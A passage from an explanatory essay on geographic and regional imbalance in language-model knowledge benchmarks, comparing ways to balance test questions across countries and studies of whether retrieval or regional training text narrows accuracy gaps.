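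They describe the harm as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs that affect people as holders of knowledge. Its forms include hermeneutical injustice, in which a group lacks the shared knowledge it needs to make sense of its own experiences, and testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes others less willing to believe a group's members. On this view, leaving a region out of a benchmark also implies that knowledge about it is less worth having.

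At least one benchmark, ListQA, gives developers little incentive to improve a model's knowledge of Africa, since doing so would hardly raise the model's ranking. But Kraft and colleagues studied benchmarks rather than developers' decisions, so they have no direct evidence that a skewed test caused anyone to neglect a region. The same gaps in knowledge could arise because there is little text about some countries. Researchers could check whether models improve faster on countries that popular benchmarks cover than on other countries with a similar amount of text.

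A second problem is that readers need to know whom a score is about. Nayeem and Rafiei distinguish source users, whose writing and judgements go into a benchmark, from target users, whose needs the score should reflect. For a set of medical exam questions, the source users are the exam writers. If a hospital in another country uses the score to choose a system for its doctors, those doctors are the target users, and the hospital can't tell from the exam's origin whether the score applies to them.

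They checked the documentation of 16 benchmarks and image collections for both kinds of user. All 16 identified their sources in a way readers could inspect. All of them also mentioned an intended use or audience, but none supported this with anything readers could inspect, such as a data field or an evaluation rule. Without a stated target, nobody can judge whether a mix of countries is right.

The makers of a skewed test can also keep it as it is and narrow their claim about what it measures. According to Kraft and colleagues, the makers of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, said explicitly that the set was not a representative sample of the questions that arise in scientific practice. The makers of ListQA could likewise describe its score as a measure of how well models recall lists that are mostly about the United States.

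Narrowing the claim takes almost no work and keeps old scores comparable with new ones. It also recognizes that some tests don't need to cover the world, since a test for American tax advisers has good reason to focus on the United States. But readers often see a score in a ranking without the description that limits it. A narrower claim also provides no evidence about the missing countries, so a developer whose chatbot serves the whole world still needs a test that covers them.

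### Methods of balancing

The main methods equalise different properties of the questions:

| Method | What it equalises | What stays uneven | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | Questions per country | Fame, difficulty and, without further quotas, topics | Finding enough entities in poorly documented countries |
| Paired regional sets | Facts of each type in two groups of countries | Countries within each group, popularity | Lost facts that lack records or translations |
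| Strata by income and density | The maximum number of questions per group | Countries within each group, groups with little data | Linking every entity to income and population data |
| Popularity matching | The spread of popularity | Importance at home, and countries if the groups are languages | Most of the candidate entities |
| Local sources | The local origin of the questions | Difficulty and topics | Local writers, reviewers and translators |

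#### Fixed quotas

A fixed quota takes the same number of entities from each country, which is difficult when a country has too few. In the invented example of successive filters, Country A had 171 usable entities and Country C had 18. A strict quota would limit both to 18 and discard about nine-tenths of Country A's. Relaxing the rules on evidence for Country C would fill a larger quota, but would probably add wrong reference answers, which lower a model's score for that country because correct answers are marked wrong.

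A quota also brings in less famous people from a small place than from a large one, as with Australia in Geo20Q+, so questions about Malta will tend to be harder than those about the United States. Separate quotas for each type of fact prevent a single template from making up most of one country's share, as the founding dates of Colombian towns do in SimpleQA.

#### Paired regional sets

A test maker can also balance two groups of countries instead of every country. *DLAMA* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) sets facts about Western countries beside facts about 22 Arab, 13 Asian and 12 South American countries. It was designed as an alternative to LAMA, an older benchmark in which models fill in the missing word in sentences such as "The capital of England is ...". LAMA's facts came from a collection that matches Wikidata statements to summaries in English Wikipedia. Within the types of fact that involve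 people or places, 63.6 percent concerned Western countries.

They built each half of a pair in the same way:

1. Choose one of 20 types of fact, such as place of birth, and request every matching statement from Wikidata for people or places in the chosen countries.
2. Rank the statements by the length of the Wikipedia article about their subject, using the longest article if several languages have one.
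3. Collect every valid answer, since a person may have two citizenships.
4. Drop facts whose subject or answer has no name in one of the languages of the test.
5. Accept broader answers where they are also right, such as "English" for "American English".
6. Keep at most 1,000 facts of each type for each half.

Keleg and Magdy ranked by article length instead of page views so that subjects from groups with little coverage on Wikipedia could still rank highly. They also treat length as a sign that editors have taken care over the facts. This is plausible but hard to verify, and nobody checked all 78,259 facts by hand.

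The Arab and Western halves still came out uneven, with 10,946 and 13,589 facts. Four types of fact explain the difference:

| Type of fact | Arab countries | Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 452 | 1,000 |
| Sister city | 67 | 468 |
| Record label | 166 | 1,000 |
| Original television network | 127 | 1,000 |

Countries are also unevenly represented within each half. Keleg and Magdy report the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they are spread. For questions that ask which country a place is in, entropy is 3.9 bits in the Arab half and 2.8 in the Western half. This is the same spread as about 15 equally common countries (2^3.9) in the Arab half and 7 (2^2.8) in the Western half. A few large countries evidently supply much of the Western half. The definition of the West also leaves out the Nordic countries and Poland.

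Balancing the entities greatly reduced BERT's lead over an Arabic model, arBERT. On the multilingual version of LAMA, BERT scored 37.9 percent with English questions, and arBERT scored 24.4 percent with Arabic ones. On the balanced Arab and Western pair, they scored 29.6 and 27.7 percent, so the lead fell from 13.5 points to 1.9. Part of the drop may come from the types of fact, which differ between the two tests.

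The pair also exposes guessing that would have looked like knowledge on a set of mostly Western works. When asked for the original language of films and other works, BERT answered "English" for 44.6 percent of the Arab ones. It was correct for 89 percent of the Western works and 36 percent of the Arab ones.

BERT scored higher on Asian facts (38.3 percent) than on the Western facts they were paired with (31.9 percent). The two halves of each pair contain roughly the same mix of fact types, but they aren't matched on how well known the subjects are or how easy the answers are to guess. A difference in scores therefore doesn't by itself measure a gap in recall.

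#### Strata by income and density

Stratified sampling divides entities into groups and draws a set number from each. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) uses such groups to limit the share of rich countries and cities in a test about distances, directions and borders. Its 12 groups combine the World Bank's four income levels with three levels of population density, so a café in central Paris belongs to the high-income, high-density group.

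For each question template and data source, they drew up to 30 entities, or combinations of entities, from each group. A program then computed the answers from map data. The result is 46,060 questions about 201 countries and territories:

| Income level | Questions | Countries and territories | Questions per country | Questions about low-density areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,243 (40%) | 76 | 240 | 5,521 |
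| Upper-middle | 9,362 (20%) | 56 | 167 | 1,156 |
| Lower-middle | 10,240 (22%) | 44 | 233 | 2,446 |
| Low | 8,215 (18%) | 25 | 329 | 502 |

If every group had reached its maximum, each income level would have 25 percent of the questions. High-income countries have 40 percent because more of their groups had enough suitable entities. Sparsely populated areas of low-income countries have 502 questions, about 1 percent of the test.

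Low-income countries are under-represented if the target is an equal number of questions per income level, but not if it is an equal number per country or per person. They have 18 percent of the questions, which is the smallest share of any income level but the most per country, and about twice their share of the world's population. These figures are group averages, and the sampling rule doesn't set a number for each country, so one country could supply most of the questions in its group.

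The method needs a lot of map data, plus an income level and a population density for every entity. One of the three data sources that Böckling and colleagues used relies largely on American records. They also released a smaller version with 5,916 questions, sampled by data source and type of spatial question. This sampling doesn't control for income or density, so users of the smaller version should recheck its balance across countries.

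#### Equal numbers at each level of popularity

Matching entities by popularity removes the objection that a measured gap exists only because one group's entities were better known. *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in its WILA-PopQA benchmark to compare people associated with nine languages, including English, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

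One study started with dead politicians, actors, writers and other creators whose Wikidata entries linked to at least nine pages across Wikipedia's language editions and related projects. It kept only people whose values for birth, death, citizenship and occupation had names in all nine of the study's languages. It then grouped them by number of links, as a measure of popularity, with each level covering a range of five links. Within each level, it drew the same number of people from every language, set by the language with the fewest. For example, if a level has 400 English speakers and 60 Hindi speakers, and no language has fewer than 60, each language contributes 60.

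This left 231 people per language, or 2,079 in total. Most candidates were lost:

| Language | Candidates with complete data | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6,075 | 231 (4%) |
| German | 1,549 | 231 (15%) |
| Arabic | 514 | 231 (45%) |
| Hindi | 275 | 231 (84%) |
| Chinese | 267 | 231 (87%) |

The smallest groups determine the size of the whole set, so adding a tenth language with only 50 candidates would cut every other language to 50 people or fewer. Requiring names in all nine languages also favours people with birthplaces and jobs that editors everywhere have described.

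Iferroudjene and colleagues balanced their set by language, not country, so the English speakers could be mostly American or include Indians and Nigerians. A politician who spoke both Hindi and English could qualify for either group. Their main finding was that the language of the question affected accuracy most, though asking in the person's own language didn't consistently help. A test maker could use the same procedure for countries, but would lose even more candidates in countries with few entries.

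Equal popularity on Wikipedia also doesn't mean equal importance at home. Suppose an American politician and a Kenyan one each get 10,000 views a month on English Wikipedia, 8,000 of them from their own country. That is about 24 views per million Americans and 145 per million Kenyans, so the Kenyan may be a household name and the American a minor official. English page views are an even worse measure of a French politician's importance at home, because most French readers use the French edition.

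The number of language editions has the same weakness, which is why Pantheon left out Tom Brady. The best measure depends on the purpose. To test whether models know less about Kenyans than about equally well-covered Americans, researchers should match people by amount of coverage. To test how well a model serves Kenyans and Americans who ask about their own public figures, they should match people by rank within each country, for example by comparing the 100 most viewed people from each. Geo20Q+ used ranks within continents.

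Ranking people by Wikipedia page views in their country's main language would make the set better reflect who is important locally. This works less well for Nigeria or India, where many people read Wikipedia in English, so views in local languages represent only some readers.

#### Questions from local sources

All these methods can miss knowledge that Wikipedia and Wikidata don't contain. Test makers can instead collect questions from people and publications in each country. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) uses this approach to test regional knowledge in many languages. The paper lists 46 data contributors besides its ten main authors, which gives an idea of the labour involved.

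The successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), has more than 220,000 questions from local sources in 91 languages and 86 countries. It sorts them into four types:

- Questions with the same answer everywhere.
- Questions whose answer depends on the country.
- Widely documented facts about a place.
- Knowledge that people express mainly through local language and culture.

Leading models generally did worst on the last type. A set built from Wikipedia would contain little of it, so a model could score equally well on two countries despite doing much worse on what people in one of them learn locally. Each question also comes with an English translation. If a model fails in Amharic but answers the English version correctly, the failure is due to the language, not the fact.

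The local origin of the questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* makes it a better test of what people in a country know, but not necessarily a fairer comparison between countries. The questions still differ in source, topic and difficulty from country to country, because a question from one country has no exact counterpart in another. The set also leaves out more than half of the world's countries.

Such a set also reflects the interests of the people who write its questions. In *TyDi QA-WANA*, Riley, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) collected 28,000 examples in ten language varieties of western Asia and northern Africa, none of them translated. They designed the collection so that people would ask about things they wanted to know. This avoids questions that only a foreigner would think of, but it leaves the mix of topics uncontrolled. Each question comes with a full article, so the set mainly tests reading.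 Testing parametric knowledge would require removing the articles and keeping only questions with a known answer.

Payment per question can be modest. For *CaLMQA* (2024), a set of culturally specific questions in 23 languages, researchers paid native speakers $0.65 to $1.33 to find each question and its answer on a website in their language. At that rate, 250 questions for each of 195 countries would cost about $32,000 to $65,000. The real cost would be higher, because these rates don't cover writing new questions or having a second person check the answers. Recruiting is also harder in some countries, since these workers had to know English and be registered on a particular online platform.

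It takes less work to write one question and change the country, but this is useful only if the question makes sense in every country. WorldBench did this with national statistics, which every country has. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that the method works badly for customs. They found a question in the cultural benchmark BLEnD about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate the holiday.

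### Names that give the answer away

A model can guess some answers from a local name. If it has never encountered Nguyễn Văn Minh, it can still guess that he was born in Vietnam and spoke Vietnamese, but the name doesn't help with his year of birth. Guessing therefore works better on sets that ask for countries, languages or religions than on sets that ask for dates, especially where names are distinctive. Maria Silva's country is harder to guess because the name is common in both Portugal and Brazil.

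Branco and colleagues criticized BertaQA, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about the Basque Country, because many of its local questions contain Basque names, which could help a model rule out the other options. For their own test, they asked nine students to write questions that any Portuguese person could answer, without mentioning Portugal or using any proper name. One example is what year "the republican revolution" took place. The final set has 327 questions in Portuguese.

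They then told the models before each question to assume the context of Portuguese culture. Each model's score rose by 20 to 42 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose the most, from 36 to 78 percent. On a Portuguese version of BLEnD, whose questions usually name the country, the same instruction changed the scores of six of the seven models by 3 points or less.

The higher scores are probably the more accurate ones for a test of parametric knowledge, although Branco and colleagues describe them as inflated. Portugal became a republic in 1910 and Brazil in 1889, so a model may answer "1889" simply because it assumes the user is Brazilian. Naming Portugal makes clear which revolution the question means without revealing the year. Gemini's 42-point rise is better evidence that it defaults to other countries than that it lacks the facts.

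A balanced knowledge test should state the country when the answer depends on it, but not when the country is the answer. Test makers can check whether names contain clues by replacing each one with an invented name from the same country. If a model still gives the original answer much more often than chance, the name reveals it. They can also remove the name from a multiple-choice question and see whether the model can still pick the right answer from the options alone.

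The Portuguese set would also be a poor basis for comparing countries because its writers were instructed to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar models got wrong. A model that knew Portugal and Spain equally well would score lower on this set than on an unfiltered set about Spain.

### Skew within a country

Questions about a single region could fill a quota for France. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) has 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the country's 13 mainland regions (counting Corsica) and about France as a whole. A model drafted the questions from French documents. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the drafts, and a second model used their comments to screen the rest.

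Averaging the published results of the 32 models with public weights gives the following accuracy for a selection of regions:

| Questions about | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| France as a whole | 141 | 68% |
| Île-de-France (Paris and its surroundings) | 324 | 64% |
| Corsica | 107 | 60% |
| Occitanie | 212 | 52% |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 52% |

A test maker who filled the French quota with questions about Paris could therefore report a score for France about 12 points higher than one who chose questions about Centre-Val de Loire. That difference is as large as gaps between countries that have attracted a good deal of attention.

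Almeida Carneiro and colleagues attribute the differences to how well training data covers each region. Corsica doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has the fewest people of the 13 regions but scores well above most of them. The mix of topics could also matter. Models did best on questions about institutions, which make up 13 percent of the questions on Île-de-France but only 4 percent of those on Centre-Val de Loire. The 12-point gap is also uncertain by several points, because there are 137 questions about Centre-Val de Loire.

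CARTE's questions aren't balanced across regions under any simple target. Bourgogne-Franche-Comté has 329 questions, slightly more than Île-de-France, which has over four times as many people. The set leaves out the overseas regions, including Martinique and Réunion. A French quota drawn from it would therefore omit regions with more than 2 million people, many of whom live in places that a worldwide test might list separately from France.

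In the United States, the division between cities and rural areas raises the same problem. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, built a test of 14,782 questions about 526 counties. One part uses 34 statistics, such as household income and votes cast. For this part, they took 60 counties from each of three groups, which they call urban, suburban and rural. The rest comes from local news and from local forums on the website Reddit, where they had no such quota:

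| Source | Urban | Suburban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2,040 | 2,040 | 2,040 |
| News and Reddit | 4,783 | 2,126 | 1,753 |
| Total | 6,823 | 4,166 | 3,793 |

The statistics are perfectly even, but 55 percent of the questions from news and Reddit are about urban counties. The statistics also cover only places with good records, because Gao and colleagues chose from the 681 counties, out of more than 3,000 in the country, that had data on all 34 measures. They acknowledge that rural counties with little online presence remain under-represented and that English sources leave out much of what Spanish-speaking and Indigenous communities know.

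Relative to population, however, the test underrepresents urban counties, which have 46 percent of its questions but more than four-fifths of the country's people. It would need more urban questions to represent the average American and more rural ones to represent the average county.

The level of detail also affects the score. Without web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 2 percent of the right value for only 12.8 percent of the county statistics. If a worldwide test asked about counties in the United States and about national facts everywhere else, models could score lowest on the United States. Test makers should ask about the same level of government in each country, as far as the records allow.

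Splitting 250 questions per country evenly across five regions, five types of fact and two levels of popularity leaves only five questions for each combination. That is enough to keep the mix similar from one country to the next, but far too few to report a separate score for, say, famous people from northern Nigeria. A test maker who wants such scores needs many more questions or fewer countries.

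## Whether retrieval narrows the gap

Letting a model search for sources narrows recall gaps when it can find published answers for every country. When documents about some countries are missing or hard to find, search can leave the gap unchanged or widen it. The evidence comes from a few studies, mostly of models that companies have since replaced.

With retrieval, a program turns the user's question into a search query, finds matching documents on the web or in a fixed collection, and adds passages from them to the prompt. The model can then answer from the passages, its weights or both, so the score no longer measures only the knowledge stored in the weights. The score also depends on what people have written about each country, how good the search is and how well the model uses the passages.

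A simple formula shows what this does to a gap between two countries:

Accuracy with search = f × r + (1 − f) × a

Here f is the share of questions for which the search finds a page with the answer, r is the model's accuracy when it has that page, and a is its accuracy from memory. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions about country A and 40 percent about country B from memory, and 98 percent about either when it has the right page. If the search finds the page for 90 percent of the questions about A, the model scores 95 percent on A. Its score on B depends on how often the search succeeds there:

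| Pages found for country B | Accuracy on B | Gap between A and B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No search for either country | 40% | 30 |
| 90% | 92% | 3 |
| 60% | 75% | 20 |
| 43% | 65% | 30 |
| 30% | 57% | 38 |

Search always helps with country B in this example, but it narrows the gap only if it finds the answer to more than about 43 percent of the questions about B. Real countries are likely to resemble the lower rows, because when people write little about a country, there is less text for the model to learn from and less for the search to find.

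### National statistics

The most favourable result comes from WorldBench, in which Moayeri and colleagues tested a Cohere model with and without web search. Search cut the model's mean error from 0.416 to 0.231, and cut the gap between the income groups with the largest and smallest errors from 0.15 to 0.02. That was the smallest income gap of any model in the study, and about what random groups of countries would produce.

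Search works unusually well for these questions because the World Bank publishes all the figures on one free website, where a figure for Chad is as easy to find as one for Switzerland. Few other kinds of fact are covered so evenly across countries.

Even so, search didn't remove every gap. All the models, including this one, had a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions, although that comparison is noisy because North America has few countries. The result also comes from a single 2023 model.

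### Claims in the news

News claims are harder to look up, because a local rumour may not appear in any reference work. *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) contains 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions. Half are true statements from leading newspapers, and half are false ones that the news agency AFP debunked. On statements that predated their training cutoff, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without search averaged 79 percent accuracy for the Global North and 65 percent for the Global South. The study counts the whole Asia-Pacific region as part of the North.

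Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, updated the statements and tested three newer models. Each model judged every statement on its own, then with tools for looking things up on Wikipedia, and finally with the article that the statement came from. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong. Their accuracy in the first two settings, in percent, was:

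| Region | GPT-4o, alone | GPT-4o, Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | Llama 3.3, alone | Llama 3.3, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43 | 19 | 66 | 24 | 67 | 58 |
| Latin America | 60 | 25 | 82 | 40 | 83 | 82 |
| Middle East | 63 | 26 | 85 | 38 | 76 | 76 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 | 42 | 87 | 46 | 84 | 85 |
| Europe | 76 | 33 | 92 | 69 | 87 | 87 |
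| North America | 75 | 52 | 97 | 74 | 96 | 93 |
| North–South gap (points) | 19.4 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 29.0 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Coelho and colleagues concluded that access to Wikipedia widened the gap. That is clear for Claude, whose gap doubled, but Llama's grew by less than 3 points and GPT-4o's didn't grow at all.

Overall accuracy fell mainly because the models stopped committing themselves. The published counts of verdicts show that when a model did answer "true" or "false", it was right about as often as before:

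| Model | "Unclear" verdicts, alone | "Unclear" verdicts, Wikipedia | Other verdicts that were right, alone | Other verdicts that were right, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 184 | 396 | 94% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 285 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7 | 24 | 83% | 84% |

When a model finds nothing about a claim on Wikipedia, it apparently often answers "unclear", even if it would have judged the claim correctly from memory. This caution has some value in a fact-checker. GPT-4o accepted 21 false statements as true without Wikipedia and only 4 with it. Counting "unclear" verdicts by region would show whether caution also explains Claude's wider gap.

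The tools were also limited, since a model could open an article by its title or a section by its heading but couldn't search the web. When GPT-4o checked a quotation about "rich Africans" attributed to Vladimir Putin, it tried to open two sections that his article didn't have before it found one on his public image.

When the models had the source article, they scored between 97 and 100 percent in every region, and the gap between North and South was 2 points or less. The test was easy because the article for a false statement was AFP's explanation of why it was false. But it shows that these models could use a document about Africa almost as well as one about North America, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the evidence.

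### Pages that leave out the answer

A search can find the right page and still miss the fact. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 2,135 companies in 15 stock market indices. They tested six models with and without the opening paragraph of each company's Wikipedia article. For most types of question, they first checked whether the paragraph contained the answer:

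| Stock market | Paragraph names the headquarters city | Paragraph gives the founding year |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83% | 59% |
| United States | 81% | 41% |
| India | 78% | 37% |
| Chile | 44% | 24% |
| Australia | 37% | 35% |
| Ghana | 27% | 61% |

The opening paragraph of a company's article would help answer questions about its headquarters three times as often for American companies as for Ghanaian ones, but it would help with founding years more often for Ghanaian companies. The Ghanaian figures cover only about 30 companies. All the answers came from the fact boxes in the same articles, so a system that read the whole page would avoid most of these failures.

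Havaldar and Santus also report that gaps between markets persisted when the paragraph did contain the answer. On questions about headquarters, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from about 52 to 62 percent in its weakest markets and stayed at 98 percent in its strongest. GPT-5 improved from about 80 to 88 percent in its weakest markets and stayed at 99 percent in its strongest.

This result conflicts with the near-perfect scores that Coelho and colleagues found, and some of the figures look wrong. On questions about a company's industry, accuracy with the paragraph was within one point of accuracy without it in all 53 groups of markets with reported results. Yet a misleading paragraph overturned more than half of the models' correct answers to the same questions, so the models were clearly using the text. The smallest Llama model chose the right founding year only 13 to 40 percent of the time even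 when the paragraph gave the year, and guessing would score 25 percent. Mixing up the answers given with and without the paragraph could produce both patterns. Until someone reruns the analysis, the result is weak evidence that models are worse at reading about unfamiliar markets.

Retrieval could also mislead a model. In the test with misleading paragraphs, Havaldar and Santus put one company's name into a description of another. Claude Sonnet 4 then abandoned 43 to 89 percent of its correct answers about headquarters, depending on the market. A search that returns a page about someone else with the same name could have a similar effect, and shared names are more common in some countries than in others.

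### Web search and smaller collections

Searching the web can help more than searching a purpose-built collection. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on BLEnD questions about daily life in ten countries. On the questions about Ethiopia, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.3 percent without retrieval, 62.9 percent with the best version of the collection and 74.2 percent with web search.

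One question asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team. Without retrieval, the model chose Real Madrid over "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club. Web search led it to the right answer, but the collection had no text about the club. The collection was also skewed toward the United States, which was the subject of about 19 percent of the entries in one of its four sources and 25 percent in another.

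Search may have helped as much with other countries, so a 14-point gain for Ethiopia doesn't by itself show that a gap narrowed. Search also made Gemini more likely to choose a stereotyped answer, instead of replying that it was unsure, when a question asked for the nationality of, say, "a fighter".

Adding text in local languages has had a small measured effect. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) added statements about local customs to questions covering 13 Arab countries and 11 Indonesian provinces. Statements in the local language helped most, but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. The statements came from a language model rather than local publications, so they may have added little information that the tested models lacked.

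### Whose documents chatbots cite

Chatbots with search often rely on international organisations for information about African countries. Hezron Ochiel's *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (African Arguments, 2026) counted 1,083 citations in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to questions about humanitarian crises in ten countries. Only 5.5 percent of the citations were to organisations based in the country concerned, while 68.8 percent were to UN agencies or other multilateral bodies. Five publishers, led by UNICEF, accounted for 40.3 percent.

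Kenya accounted for 31 of the 60 local citations. None of the 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of Congo were local, and none of those about Sudan were either. Ochiel couldn't capture every citation from some of the chatbots, but ChatGPT's records were complete and gave a similar local share of 7.2 percent.

Ochiel didn't grade the answers, so the count doesn't measure their accuracy. UN agencies collect much of their data inside these countries, and their estimate of how many people have fled their homes may be the best available. The count also doesn't show that the chatbots passed over better local sources, since Ochiel didn't measure how many existed. He asked every question in English, which puts publications in French, Arabic and Portuguese at a disadvantage.

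The count does show that the chatbots depend on a few publishers. If those publishers miss an event, the chatbots are likely to miss it too. Researchers could test the effect on accuracy by having local journalists grade the answers, then comparing the grades of answers that cite local sources with those of answers that don't.

Publishing something online doesn't guarantee that a search will find it. University of Cape Town's *Making African AI Visible* (2025) describes a talk by Chris Emezue of Lanfrica Labs about a translation dataset for Ibibio, a Nigerian language. Someone published 1,820 lines of translations years ago in a Google Sheets file, but a Google search is likely to report that no widely recognised dataset exists.

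### Adding regional text to training

Developers can also train models on more text from a region, which would improve parametric knowledge itself. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained small models from scratch on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia or Europe, using the same amount of text for each. Every model was better at predicting new articles from its own continent than articles from the others. This suggests that regional text teaches a model about the region, but familiarity with local names and style also helps a model predict articles, so this test doesn't measure factual recall.

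They also trained models on news from all four continents, with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. The test had 1,700 questions that named no country, such as which agency publishes census figures. Each model received every question twice, with labels for two countries that have different answers. The researchers counted how often it favoured the right country's answer both times:

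| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Labels added 2 to 3 points, while tripling the model's size added at least 15. Labels mainly reduce a model's tendency to default to one country, because they help it choose between facts it has already seen. They can't supply facts missing from the training text.

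To measure how regional text affects recall, researchers could train two models on data that differs only in the amount of text about Ghana, then ask both models about Ghana and several other countries. The comparison would show how much the extra text improves recall for Ghana and whether it reduces accuracy for the other countries.
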